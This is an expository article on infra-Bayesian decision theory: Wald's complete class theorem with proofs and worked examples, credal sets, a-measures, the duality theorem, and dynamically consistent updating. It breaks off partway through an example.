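# Infra-Bayesian beliefs, worst-case expected value and the complete class theorem

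## What do classical expected utility and the complete class theorem say?

Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory, an account of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel (who posts as Diffractor) developed it as a generalisation of classical Bayesian theory. A classical Bayesian agent has a single probability distribution over the ways the world might be and picks the option with the highest expected utility under that distribution. An infra-Bayesian agent instead has a set of measures (roughly, a set of probability distributions) and values each option by its lowest expectation over the set. Several well-known theorems support the classical theory. One is the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, and the infra-Bayesian complete class theorem is a counterpart to it. The proof of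 Wald's theorem needs only a little geometry, and knowing it makes the later disputes about worst-case values much easier to follow.

### States, policies and expected utility

A decision problem has a set of states, which are the ways the world might be. Exactly one state is actual, and the agent does not know which. Before acting, the agent may observe something whose probability depends on the state. A policy specifies an action for every possible sequence of observations. A utility function assigns a number to each combination of state and action, with higher numbers for better results. Statisticians usually use losses instead, which are utilities with the sign reversed.

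Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, used the example of a buyer deciding whether to accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods. The state is the share of units that are defective. Inspecting every unit costs too much, so the buyer inspects a random sample. One policy is to accept the batch if at most one unit in a sample of twenty is defective. The buyer can calculate how well this policy does on average if 2% of the batch is defective, or if 10% is, without any opinion on how likely either figure is.

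That opinion is the prior, which is the set of probabilities an agent gives to its hypotheses (here, the states) before it observes anything. If n states have prior probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and a policy's average utility is vᵢ when state i is the actual one, then the policy's expected utility is p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ. An agent that maximises expected utility picks a policy that makes this sum as large as possible. Statisticians call such a policy a Bayes rule, or Bayes solution, for that prior.

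This leaves open where the utilities and the probabilities come from. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as given and derived the utilities from preferences. If an agent's preferences between lotteries with known odds satisfy a few axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The most important axiom is independence, which requires that mixing each of two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.

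In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both a utility function and a probability distribution from axioms about how an agent ranks acts, which are functions from states to consequences.

Wald's complete class theorem takes the utilities in each state as given and requires only that no other policy dominates the one the agent has chosen. It then derives a prior under which that policy maximizes expected utility.

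### The theorem

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Statisticians call an undominated policy admissible. By the complete class theorem, every admissible policy maximises expected utility for some prior if the problem has finitely many states, actions and observations and the agent may randomise.

The theorem's name comes from Wald, who called a class of policies complete if, for every policy outside the class, some policy inside it dominates that policy. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947) shows that, under weak conditions, for any policy that is not a Bayes solution, some Bayes solution does at least as well in every state. His 1950 book proves a stronger result for the finite case, that the Bayes solutions form a complete class. An undominated policy cannot lie outside a complete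 class, so in the finite case it must be a Bayes solution.

Wald said he discussed Bayes solutions mainly because they enter into the basic results. He was not arguing that statisticians ought to have priors, and he thought that in many problems nobody can postulate a prior or nobody knows what it is.

The theorem fails if the agent can't randomise. *Complete Class* (Abram Demski, 2018) gives an example with two states and three actions worth (1, 10), (10, 1) and (2, 2), where the numbers are the utilities in states one and two. Neither of the first two actions dominates (2, 2), but no prior makes (2, 2) optimal, because one of the other two always has an expected utility of at least 5.5. If the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the first two actions, it gets (5.5, 5.5) in expectation. This dominates (2, 2), so (2, 2) is no longer a counterexample.

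### The proof

The average utilities of each policy π form a vector v(π) = (v₁, …, vₙ), a point in n-dimensional space with one coordinate for each state. Each average uses only the probabilities of the observations given that state and of any random choices the agent makes, so it does not yet involve a prior over states.

The attainable points form a convex set, which means the set contains the whole segment between any two of its points. If the agent follows π with probability q and another policy ρ otherwise, its average utility in every state is the weighted average of theirs. The mixture's point is therefore q·v(π) + (1 − q)·v(ρ), which lies on the segment between v(π) and v(ρ). With k actions and m possible observations, there are kᵐ policies that do not randomise, and the University of Washington lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* show that every randomised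 policy is a mixture of these. The attainable set V is therefore a polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners.

Let v* be the vector of an undominated policy, and let Q be the set of vectors larger than v* in every coordinate. No point of Q is attainable, because a policy that reached it would dominate the original policy. Q contains points arbitrarily close to v*, so v* lies on the boundary of V.

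V and Q are both convex and have no point in common. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result of geometry, a flat surface then fits between them (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). In symbols, there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, not all zero, and a number c such that

w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ ≤ c for every v in V,

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ c for every x in Q.

Points of Q come arbitrarily close to v*, so the weighted sum at v* is at least c. But v* also belongs to V, so the sum is at most c. It therefore equals c, and no attainable vector has a higher weighted sum. Geometers call the surface a supporting hyperplane because it touches V at v*.

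None of the weights can be negative. If w₁ were, one could take a point of Q and raise its first coordinate without limit. The point would stay in Q while its weighted sum fell below c, which contradicts the second inequality. The weights are thus non-negative with a positive total, and dividing each by the total gives numbers p₁, …, pₙ that sum to one. These form a prior, the weighted sum is now expected utility under that prior, and v* maximises it. (The lecture notes have a shorter proof of this half: "See the picture!")

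### Two examples

Take two states and four policies with payoff vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4). The last is dominated, since (0.6, 0.6) is better in both states. The other three are undominated, even by mixtures. If p is the probability of state one, their expected payoffs are p, 1 − p and 0.6, so the third policy is optimal exactly when p is between 0.4 and 0.6 inclusive. Geometrically, (0.6, 0.6) is a corner of the attainable set, and each of these values of p gives a different line that touches the set there. The steepest line has weights (0.6, 0.4) and runs along the edge to (1, 0), and the flattest has weights (0.4, 0.6) and runs along the edge to (0, 1). No prior makes (0.4, 0.4) optimal, because its expected payoff is 0.4 for every p, which is less than 0.6.

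When the agent observes something before acting, the vectors take more work to compute, but nothing else changes. In an example from the Washington notes, someone draws a ball from one of two urns, and the agent sees its colour and guesses which urn it came from. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls; urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. The loss from a wrong guess is 10 if the ball came from urn 1 and 6 if it came from urn 2. The agent has eight policies that don't involve randomising. The last column follows from the notes' formula for expected loss.

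| Guess urn 1 on | Average loss if urn 1 | Average loss if urn 2 | Optimal when the prior probability of urn 1 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| no colour | 10 | 0 | up to 0.146 |
| green | 3 | 1.2 | 0.146 to 0.545 |
| blue | 8 | 2.4 | never |
| red | 9 | 2.4 | never |
| red, blue | 7 | 4.8 | never |
| red, green | 2 | 3.6 | never |
| blue, green | 1 | 3.6 | 0.545 to 0.706 |
| every colour | 0 | 6 | 0.706 and above |

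The four policies marked "never" are the dominated ones. At the changeover point of 6/11 (about 0.545), the agent is indifferent about what to guess on blue. One of the tied policies always guesses urn 1 on green and guesses urn 1 on blue with probability 9/22. Its average loss is 24/11 (about 2.18) whichever urn is the true one, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss. So a policy that minimises worst-case loss in this problem also maximises expected utility for a particular prior. Wald proved that this happens under general conditions, and he called such a prior least favourable.

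### The converse, and infinitely many states

A policy can be optimal for some prior and still be dominated. If an agent is certain of state one, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) tie, so the first is optimal although the second dominates it. But a policy is undominated if it is optimal for a prior with full support, meaning one that gives every state a positive probability. Any policy that dominated it would do at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Since that state has positive probability, the dominating policy would have higher expected utility, and the first would not be optimal. Demski's "if and only if" statement of the theorem requires only that a policy be optimal for some prior, so the direction from optimal to undominated needs the full-support condition.

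The prior in the theorem cannot always have full support. Demski at first thought it could, but a commenter, jessicata, gave a forecasting game as a counterexample. The agent names a probability h that a coin will land heads, and loses h² if it lands tails and (1 − h)² if it lands heads. Naming zero is undominated because every other choice loses more if the coin lands tails, but it is optimal only for an agent certain of tails. Demski conceded the point but suspected that his original claim might hold when there are only finitely many actions.

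It does survive, at least when the observations are finite in number too. Economists study the same geometry with people in place of states, and *["Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima]*

Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved in 1953 that every undominated vector of a closed convex set is a limit of vectors that maximise a sum with strictly positive weights. A polytope has only finitely many faces, edges and corners, and the maximisers of any such sum fill one of them. Taking limits therefore adds no new vectors, so every undominated policy maximises expected value under some full-support prior. This argument doesn't apply to the forecasting game, because its infinitely many actions give the attainable set a curved edge.

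Infinitely many states cause more serious problems. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models*, a 2021 paper, proves a version of the theorem for a compact set of states (roughly, closed and bounded) on which every policy's average loss varies continuously, with a further closure condition on the attainable losses. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) point out in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* that without compactness or continuity, an undominated policy may be optimal for no prior. For example, suppose the sample average is used to estimate the mean of a normal distribution, with squared error as the loss. Nothing dominates this estimate, but it is optimal only in the limit of ever more spread-out priors. Duanmu and colleagues restore the link between being undominated and being optimal for some prior, for any convex set of policies, by allowing priors to give some states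 an infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number.

The theorem also assumes some probability from the start, in the chance of each observation given the state, in the agent's coin flips, and in utilities that already average over both. Demski removes the observation probabilities by splitting states more finely, so that "the temperature is zero and the thermometer reads one" is a separate state. He proposes treating the coin flips the same way and deriving the utilities from preferences within each state, but he only sketches these steps.

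### From one choice to a ranking

The theorem supplies a prior under which an undominated policy maximises expected utility, but that prior need not be the agent's own. Suppose an agent gives state one a probability of 0.9 and picks (0, 1) in the four-policy example. Under its own prior, its expected utility is 0.1, when another policy would have given it 0.9. Its choice is still undominated, so it is optimal under some other prior. There is a separate dispute about whether results of this kind give anyone a reason to maximise expected utility.

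The prior that justifies an agent's choice can also change from one problem to the next. An agent following the simplest maximin rule picks the policy with the highest worst-case payoff across the states. Among the four policies it picks (0.6, 0.6), which maximises expected utility only if p is between 0.4 and 0.6. If its only options are (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.1), it picks the second, which maximises expected utility only if p is at most 0.1. No single prior makes both choices optimal.

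A commenter on Demski's post made a related point about bargaining, where the weights apply to people instead of states. If no change to a bargain would help one person without hurting another, the bargain maximises some weighted sum of utilities. But the bargainers need not have reached it by maximising that sum, and the weights are a rationalisation after the fact. Demski basically agreed.

Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes that agents who attach no single probability to the states choose as if they maximised expected utility, even though their preferences may conflict with it. Furtado (2022), in *The Behavioral Implications of Statistical Decision Theory*, distinguishes expected-utility maximisers from maximin agents by how they reduce a payoff vector to one number. An expected-utility maximiser takes the average under a prior,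 and a maximin agent takes the lowest entry.

In the four-policy example, both kinds of agent can choose (0.6, 0.6). The maximin agent ranks (0.4, 0.4) second, above (1, 0) and (0, 1), because the lowest payoff of each of those is zero. An expected-utility maximiser values (1, 0) at p and (0, 1) at 1 − p, so it values at least one of them at 0.5 or more, which is higher than its value of 0.4 for (0.4, 0.4). No prior therefore reproduces the maximin agent's ranking, although a range of priors fits its choice.

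## What is an infra-Bayesian belief, and how does it give an expected value?

An infra-Bayesian agent values an option by averaging its payoff vector under every distribution in a set and taking the lowest average. A larger set makes the agent more cautious, and the rule lies between expected utility and the simplest maximin rule. The reasons for using a set come from learning theory and from the difficulty an agent has when all of its hypotheses are false.

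### Non-realizability

A learning problem is realizable if one of the agent's hypotheses describes the true environment exactly, and non-realizable otherwise. The entry on nLab, a wiki for mathematicians, describes infra-Bayesianism as a theory of reinforcement learning (learning by acting and collecting rewards) for the non-realizable case.

Appel and Kosoy set out the theory in 2020 in a series of online posts, under the names Diffractor and Vanessa. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, they argue that realizable problems are usually only toy models, because an agent can use only hypotheses it can compute with, and the world is bigger than the agent. The world contains the agent itself and perhaps other, more complex agents. Even Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, has this problem. No computer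 program can carry it out, so a world containing a machine that did would match none of its hypotheses.

A Bayesian agent in this position can make bad predictions even about things it could have predicted well. Suppose it watches an endless string of bits in which every second bit is 0. The other bits come from a process it cannot model, which produces ones and zeros equally often. The agent starts with two hypotheses. The patterned hypothesis is that every second bit is 0 and each of the others is 1 with probability 0.99. The coin-toss hypothesis is that every bit is the toss of a fair coin. The patterned hypothesis is right about the regular zeros, but it predicts the other bits so badly that the odds shift against it by an average factor of about 2.5 with each pair of bits, or about 100 million after forty bits. The agent is then almost certain that every bit is a fair coin toss, including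 the next regular zero.

A third hypothesis, with regular zeros and fair coin tosses in between, would fix this example. But the general problem remains, because a classical hypothesis has to assign probabilities to everything, and its wrong predictions about one part of the world count against it even when it predicts another part correctly.

Diffractor and Vanessa propose hypotheses that describe only part of the environment and leave the rest open. In their example, the hypothesis "every other bit is a 0" is the set of all probability distributions over infinite bit strings in which those bits are 0 with probability one, whatever the probabilities of the remaining bits. The true distribution can belong to a set that the agent can describe even if the distribution itself is too complicated for the agent to write down.

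Statistical learning theory has guarantees for non-realizable prediction problems. Diffractor and Vanessa found few such guarantees for reinforcement learning, where the agent's actions affect what it sees next. Even for a Bayesian who observes without acting, the best result they found requires ergodicity (roughly, that long-run averages converge).

### Credal sets and lower expectations

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. It contains every mixture of its members (convexity) and the limit of every convergent sequence of its members (closure).

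Take a coin whose chance of heads, p, lies somewhere between 1/3 and 2/3. The agent has no view about where in that range p lies. This is Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty to which the agent attaches no single probability. An option that pays x on heads and y on tails has an expected payoff of px + (1 − p)y. As p varies this traces a straight line, so its lowest value comes at one end of the range. The worst-case expected value of the option, also known as its lower expectation, is therefore

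h(x, y) = min((x + 2y)/3, (2x + y)/3).

This is the ordinary average of x and y, minus one sixth of the gap between them.

A bet that pays 1 on heads has a value of 1/3, and so does a bet that pays 1 on tails. Someone who holds both bets gets 1 for certain, and the pair has a value of 1 rather than 2/3. No single probability produces these numbers, since the chances of heads and tails would have to add up to 2/3. (Daniel Ellsberg's urns, which economists use to test their axioms, elicit choices of this kind from people.)

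How an agent ranks policies can depend on the width of the range. In the four-policy example from the last section, the maximin agent ranked (0.4, 0.4) above (1, 0). An agent whose range for p is 1/3 to 2/3 agrees, since it values (1, 0) at 1/3. If the range narrows to 0.45 to 0.55, the value of (1, 0) rises to 0.45 and the ranking reverses. The lower expectation is the lowest payoff in any state when the credal set contains every distribution, and the ordinary expected value when it contains only one.

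Requiring a credal set to be closed and convex doesn't change the value of any option. Suppose p could be anything above 1/3 but not 1/3 itself. The expected payoff of a bet on heads can then get arbitrarily close to 1/3 without reaching it. The value of the bet is the infimum, the greatest number that none of the expected payoffs falls below, which is 1/3 whether or not the set includes the limit. Adding mixtures to make the set convex doesn't change any value either, because the expected payoff under a mixture is never lower than the lowest expected payoff under the distributions in it. The two end points 1/3 and 2/3 therefore give every option the same value as the whole interval does. Likewise, an agent that knows only that p is at most 1/4 or at least 3/4 can add everything in between without changing any value.

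An agent combines two pieces of knowledge by intersecting their sets of distributions. If it learns that a coin's chance of heads is at least 1/3 and at most 1/2, it keeps the distributions that satisfy both conditions. The intersection is empty if the two pieces of knowledge contradict each other. For example, no distribution satisfies both "every second bit is 0" and "every third bit is 1", because the sixth bit would have to be both 0 and 1.

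If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected payoff is at least the lower expectation. Diffractor and Vanessa use the name Murphy for whatever picks the worst member of the set, but they don't assume that the world is hostile. If it isn't, the agent will do better than the lower expectation.

Credal sets are much older than infra-Bayesianism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, models of this type have a long history and have attracted growing interest in recent years. Kosoy and Appel arrived at them independently. They added extra data to the sets, which makes consistent updating possible, and connected them to reinforcement learning.

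Diffractor and Vanessa now call the notation in their 2020 posts obsolete and advise newcomers to start with Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead. Gelb works mainly with credal sets, which the 2020 posts call crisp infradistributions. She also uses losses where the older posts use payoffs, so the worst case is the highest expected loss over the set. If the loss is 1 minus the payoff, the highest expected loss is 1 minus the lowest expected payoff, and the two conventions lead to the same choices. She writes □X for the credal sets over a space X, while the older posts use □X for the more general beliefs described next.

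### A scale and a constant

An agent that updates on an observation has to keep track of how probable each distribution made that observation, and of the payoff it would have had if it had observed something else. Otherwise its later choices can contradict its own plan. Each distribution μ in the set therefore comes with two extra numbers, a scale λ ≥ 0 and a constant b ≥ 0. The pair (λμ, b) is an a-measure, short for affine measure. It values a payoff function f, which assigns each state a payoff between 0 and 1, at

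λ × (the mean of f under μ) + b.

If the coin is fair, λ = 1/2 and b = 1/4, a bet that pays 1 on heads has a value of 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 = 1/2. Every option has a value between 1/4 and 3/4 under this a-measure, because the constant always contributes 1/4 and the agent's choice can add at most 1/2.

The value of f under a set of a-measures is the lowest value that any a-measure in the set gives f. As before, h(f) stands for this value, and we take the infimum if there is no lowest value.

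Dividing an ordinary measure by its total turns it into a probability distribution. Similarly, a set of a-measures is normalised if h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, where 0 and 1 stand for the options that yield 0 and 1, respectively, in every state. If a set fails this test, we can normalise it by subtracting h(0) from every constant and then dividing all the measures and constants by h(1) − h(0). For example, the pair (0.6μ, 0.1) and (0.3ν, 0.2) has h(0) = 0.1 and h(1) = 0.5. Subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.4 gives (1.5μ, 0) and (0.75ν, 0.25), which pass. The scales in a normalised set can be below or above 1, as 0.75 and 1.5 are here.

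This recipe fails only if h(0) = h(1), which means the worst-case expected value is the same whatever the agent does. This failure corresponds to conditioning on a probability-zero event in the classical theory.

Normalisation fixes the values of the constant payoffs 0 and 1, but not of those in between. Take the a-measures (2μ, 0) and (0, 1). The first values a constant payoff c at 2c and the second values everything at 1, so

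h(c) = min(2c, 1).

A certain payoff of 0.3 has a value of 0.6, and every certain payoff from 0.5 upwards has a value of 1. An update can produce the pair of a-measures that gives these values. Suppose one hypothesis made the agent's latest observation certain, while another made it impossible and gave a payoff of 0.5 instead. The a-measures before normalisation are (μ, 0) and (0, 0.5), and dividing them by h(1) = 0.5 gives the pair. So h(f) is in general a rescaled score, not the amount the agent expects to receive.

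Under a normalised set, the expected value of a constant payoff c is never less than c. Each a-measure in the set has b ≥ 0 and λ + b ≥ 1, and gives c an expected value of λc + b, which equals c(λ + b) + (1 − c)b. The first term is at least c and the second is at least zero.

### Sets that give the same values

Two different sets of a-measures can give the same value for each payoff function, as the interval and its end points did. It would be odd to count such sets as different beliefs, so Kosoy and Appel enlarge each set as far as possible without changing any value. Equivalent sets then become the same set.

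Taking limits and mixtures adds some of the points that leave a set's expected values unchanged. The rest are points that are never the worst case. Suppose a set contains the a-measure (H, 0), where H is the distribution that makes heads certain. This a-measure gives each option a value equal to its payoff on heads. The a-measure (0, 1) gives every option a value of 1, which is never less than the payoff on heads, so adding it to the set leaves the expected values unchanged. But (0, 1) minus (H, 0) is (−H, 1), whose measure is negative on heads, so no a-measure can be added to (H, 0) to give (0, 1).

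For this reason the theory allows signed a-measures, or sa-measures. An sa-measure is a pair (m, b) in which m may be negative in some states, provided that b is at least as large as the total size of the negative part. This condition holds exactly when the pair gives every payoff function a value of zero or more. The payoff function with the lowest value pays 1 wherever m is negative and 0 everywhere else, and its value is b minus the total size of the negative part.

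The upper completion of a set contains every sum of a member of the set and an sa-measure. A minimal point is a member that does not equal a different member plus an sa-measure. Since adding an sa-measure never lowers a value, the minimal points alone determine h. In the coin example, the minimal points are the distributions with p between 1/3 and 2/3, each with λ = 1 and b = 0.

The definition of an infradistribution requires every minimal point to be an ordinary a-measure, so the negative parts never affect an expected value. Diffractor and Vanessa compare these negative parts to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear in intermediate steps but not in final results.

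In later work, Kosoy and Appel allow any bounded payoff function, including those with negative payoffs. Any pair with a nonzero measure then gives some payoff function a negative value, so the only harmless additions are those that raise b. That version doesn't use signed measures.

### The duality theorem

An infradistribution has a second description that does not mention sets. Suppose the space of states is compact. Finite spaces are, and so is the space of infinite bit strings. Payoff functions are continuous and take values between 0 and 1. An infradistribution is a nonempty set of sa-measures that is closed, convex, upper-complete (equal to its own upper completion) and normalised, and whose minimal points are a-measures with scales no greater than some bound L. By the duality theorem, the function h that it defines has four properties:

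- It is monotone, so if g pays at least as much as f in every state, then h(g) ≥ h(f).
- It is concave, so h(qf + (1 − q)g) ≥ q·h(f) + (1 − q)·h(g) for every q between 0 and 1.
- It is normalised, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.
- It is Lipschitz, so changing every payoff by at most ε changes h by at most Lε.

Conversely, every function h with these properties comes from exactly one infradistribution. That infradistribution is the set of all pairs (m, b) that give every payoff function f a value of at least h(f). The theorem is named after the Legendre-Fenchel transform, which converts a concave function into the set of planes that lie above it.

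One can weaken the Lipschitz condition to uniform continuity, which requires only that small enough changes in the payoffs produce changes in h as small as one likes. The scales of the minimal points may then grow without bound. For example, with only one state, a payoff function is a single number x between 0 and 1, and h(x) = √x is monotone, concave, normalised and uniformly continuous. Its slope is infinite at x = 0, so no bound L exists. The a-measures that define h are the tangent lines to the curve, which have scale 1/(2√t) and constant √t/2 for each t between 0 and 1, so the scale goes to infinity as t approaches 0. An advantage of uniform continuity is that it is preserved under limits, whereas a sequence of Lipschitz functions can converge to one that isn't Lipschitz.

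On a space that is not compact, such as the natural numbers, h must also meet a further condition. For every ε > 0, there must be a compact set such that changing payoffs only outside it, by at most d, changes h by at most εd. This excludes complete ignorance over the natural numbers, because h would then be the lowest payoff, which might lie outside any given compact set.

### A proof for finitely many states

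With n states, a payoff function is a point f = (f₁, …, fₙ) in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ. An a-measure gives it the value m₁f₁ + … + mₙfₙ + b, where mᵢ is λ times the probability of state i. The graph of this value is a flat surface above the cube.

Going from sets to functions is the easy direction. Raising payoffs can't lower the value under any a-measure, so it can't lower the lowest value, and h is monotone. Under each a-measure, the value of a mixture of f and g is the same mixture of their values, which is at least the mixture of h(f) and h(g), so h is concave. If every payoff changes by at most ε, the value under each a-measure changes by at most λε ≤ Lε, so the lowest value also changes by at most Lε.

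For the other direction, suppose h has the four properties. Because h is concave, the region below its graph is convex. Choose a payoff function f* strictly inside the cube. The region has a supporting hyperplane at the point of the graph above f*, by the same result that gave the prior in the proof of the complete class theorem. Because f* is not on the edge of the cube, this hyperplane is not vertical, so it is the graph of some function m₁f₁ + … + mₙfₙ + b. This function is at least h everywhere and equals h at f*.

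The hyperplane has to stay on or above the graph of h, so no mᵢ can be negative. If one were, raising fᵢ slightly from f* would take the hyperplane below h(f*), while h would not fall. At f = 0 the hyperplane has height b, so b must be at least h(0) = 0. The hyperplane thus corresponds to an a-measure. Its scale λ is at most L, because lowering every payoff by a small ε from f* lowers the hyperplane by ελ and lowers h by at most εL.

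If f* is on the boundary of the cube, some sequence of interior points converges to it. These points' a-measures have scales of at most L and constants of at most 1, so a subsequence of the a-measures converges, and its limit touches the graph of h at f*. Therefore, at every point of the cube, h equals the lowest value given by a collection of a-measures. The closed, convex upper completion of that collection is an infradistribution that yields h.

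It remains to show that no other infradistribution yields the same h. Suppose A and B are both closed, convex and upper-complete, and that some point of A does not belong to B. A hyperplane separates that point from B, so there are numbers g₁, …, gₙ and k for which the expression

g₁m₁ + … + gₙmₙ + kb

is lower at that point than anywhere on B, by a definite margin. One can add arbitrarily large sa-measures to members of B without leaving B. The expression therefore can't be negative for any sa-measure, or it would fall without limit on B. Applied to the sa-measure (0, 1), this shows that k ≥ 0. Writing δᵢ for the distribution that makes state i certain, (δᵢ, 0) shows that gᵢ ≥ 0 and (−δᵢ, 1) shows that gᵢ ≤ k. If k were zero, the whole expression would be zero and would separate nothing, so k is positive. Dividing by k turns the numbers gᵢ into payoffs between 0 and 1. They form a payoff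 function to which A gives a lower value than B does.

The argument has the same outline for infinite compact spaces, but it uses the Hahn-Banach theorem, an infinite-dimensional version of the separating hyperplane theorem, in place of the finite-dimensional one. Bounding the scales also takes much more work.

### Where ordinary probability fits

If an infradistribution has only one minimal point, normalisation requires that point to have b = 0 and λ = 1. The point is then a probability distribution μ, and h(f) is the classical expected value of f under μ. This h is linear, meaning that the value of a mixture of two payoff functions equals the same mixture of their values.

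The converse also holds. With finitely many states, a linear h that is monotone and normalised is a weighted average of the payoffs, and the weights form a probability distribution μ. Any other pair (m, b) that lies on or above h for every payoff function differs from (μ, 0) by an sa-measure, so (μ, 0) is the only minimal point. The classical beliefs are therefore exactly those with a linear h. Every other infradistribution gives some mixture of payoff functions a higher value than the same mixture of their individual values, as in the coin example, where half a bet on heads plus half a bet on tails pays 1/2 for certain.

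Several classes lie between the general case and the classical one. The table gives an example of each for a coin, with payoffs of x on heads and y on tails. The rules apply to the later version of the theory, in which payoffs can be any real numbers.

| Type of belief | Rule for h | Minimal points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General infradistribution | monotone, concave, normalised, Lipschitz | a-measures | min(x + y, 1) |
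| Homogeneous | h(af) = a·h(f) for every a ≥ 0 | b = 0 | min(x, 2y) |
| C-additive | h(f + c) = h(f) + c for every constant c | λ = 1 | min(x, y + 1/4) |
| Crisp (a credal set) | both of the two rules above | λ = 1 and b = 0 | min((x + 2y)/3, (2x + y)/3) |
| Single distribution | linear | one distribution | (x + y)/2 |

The homogeneous example gives the payoffs (0.8, 0.2) a value of 0.4. Adding 0.1 to both payoffs raises the value to 0.6, twice the increase that C-additivity allows. Among constants, only negative ones get the wrong value. For example, a guaranteed payoff of −1 gets a value of −2. The C-additive example gives every constant the correct value but isn't homogeneous. It gives (1, 0) a value of 1/4, and halving the payoffs leaves the value at 1/4.

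These rules are useful in tasks with many steps. If an agent has already collected a reward r and discounts everything that follows by a factor γ, a crisp belief satisfies h(r + γf) = r + γh(f), so the agent can set aside r and evaluate only the future. If the belief is only C-additive, the agent can take out r but not γ.

The belief that every other bit is a 0 is crisp, and of an especially simple type that Kosoy and Appel call sharp. Its credal set contains every distribution over the bit strings with that property, so h(f) is the lowest payoff on any such string. An agent can also mix ignorance with ordinary probability, for example by believing that the even-numbered bits are independent tosses of a fair coin while having no view about the odd-numbered ones. That belief is crisp but not sharp, because it assigns definite probabilities to part of the string. According to nLab, infradistributions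 generalise credal sets, which generalise probability distributions.

### Mixing beliefs and uniting them

An agent with several hypotheses can combine them in two ways. Suppose a coin came from one of two mints. A coin from the north mint lands heads with probability between 0.2 and 0.4, and a coin from the south mint lands heads with probability between 0.6 and 1.

If the agent thinks the two mints are equally likely, it mixes the two beliefs with weight ½ each. An option's value is then the average of its values under the two hypotheses, h = ½h₁ + ½h₂. The mixed set contains the average of every pair of distributions, one from each set, so the chance of heads ranges from 0.4 to 0.7.

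If the agent has no idea which mint the coin came from, it combines the two beliefs under Knightian uncertainty. The value of an option is then the lower of its values under the two beliefs, h = min(h₁, h₂). The combined credal set contains both original sets and all mixtures of their members, so the chance of heads can be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.

| Bet that pays 1 on | North mint | South mint | Mixed half and half | United |
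|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| tails | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Both operations produce an infradistribution when there are finitely many hypotheses. Mixing an infinite list of hypotheses by probability produces one only if the average of their Lipschitz bounds is finite.

The difference between weighting hypotheses by probability and uniting them matters most when one hypothesis is a disaster. Suppose someone can spend the day on a profitable game or on saying goodbye to friends. If life goes on as normal, the game has a value of 0.9 and the goodbyes 0.3. If a meteor strikes, the values are 0.01 and 0.02. With a 5% probability of the meteor, the game has the higher expected value, about 0.86 to 0.29. If the two hypotheses are united instead, each option is valued by its worst case, which is the meteor, so the goodbyes come out ahead by 0.02 to 0.01.

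In a probability mixture, a hypothesis under which the agent's actions make no difference doesn't affect the agent's choice, because it adds the same amount to the value of every option. In a union, it can leave the agent with no reason to prefer one option to another, because if it gives every option a value of zero, the union does too.

An infra-Bayesian agent normally has an ordinary prior over its hypotheses, but has Knightian uncertainty, rather than probabilities, within each one. One way to arrive at such a prior is to start with a classical prior that favours simple hypotheses but is too hard to compute with, then replace each hypothesis with a coarser property that the agent can handle. The probabilities carry over to the properties. An agent that doubts these probabilities can have a credal set of priors, and then values an option by its lowest average value under any prior in the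 set.

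## How does an infra-Bayesian agent update without overturning its own plan?

The values in the last section are for an agent that has not yet observed anything. After making observations, the agent has to update its set of distributions. If it uses the naive method of conditioning each distribution separately, as a classical Bayesian does with a single one, and then taking the lowest of the new expected values, it can abandon a plan that had the best worst-case value available.

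An agent is dynamically consistent if its preferences after an observation agree with the plan it judged best beforehand. Diffractor and Vanessa required dynamic consistency of any update rule. They found no good rule for plain sets of environments, so they gave each distribution a scale and a constant.

### COPY and REVERSE HEADS

The example is a game with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". In the COPY environment, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in. It has four deterministic policies.

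| Answer if heads | Answer if tails | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands. (With a random number generator the agent could do better, by saying "heads" a quarter of the time when the coin lands heads, which guarantees 0.625. Diffractor and Vanessa leave randomising out, partly because the environment might be able to observe or tamper with the generator.)

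If the coin lands heads, conditioning on that result doesn't help the agent tell which environment it is in, because both gave heads a probability of one half. Saying "heads" yields 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" yields 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Each answer has a worst case of 0, so a naive updater is indifferent between them, even though one was worth twice as much as the other before the toss.

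With a small change to the game, the naive updater is no longer indifferent and reverses its plan. Suppose REVERSE HEADS gives 0.1 instead of 0 for saying "heads" after heads. Always saying "tails" still guarantees 0.5, while switching to "heads" after heads guarantees only 0.3. But once the coin has landed heads, the naive updater values "heads" at 0.1 and "tails" at 0, so it switches.

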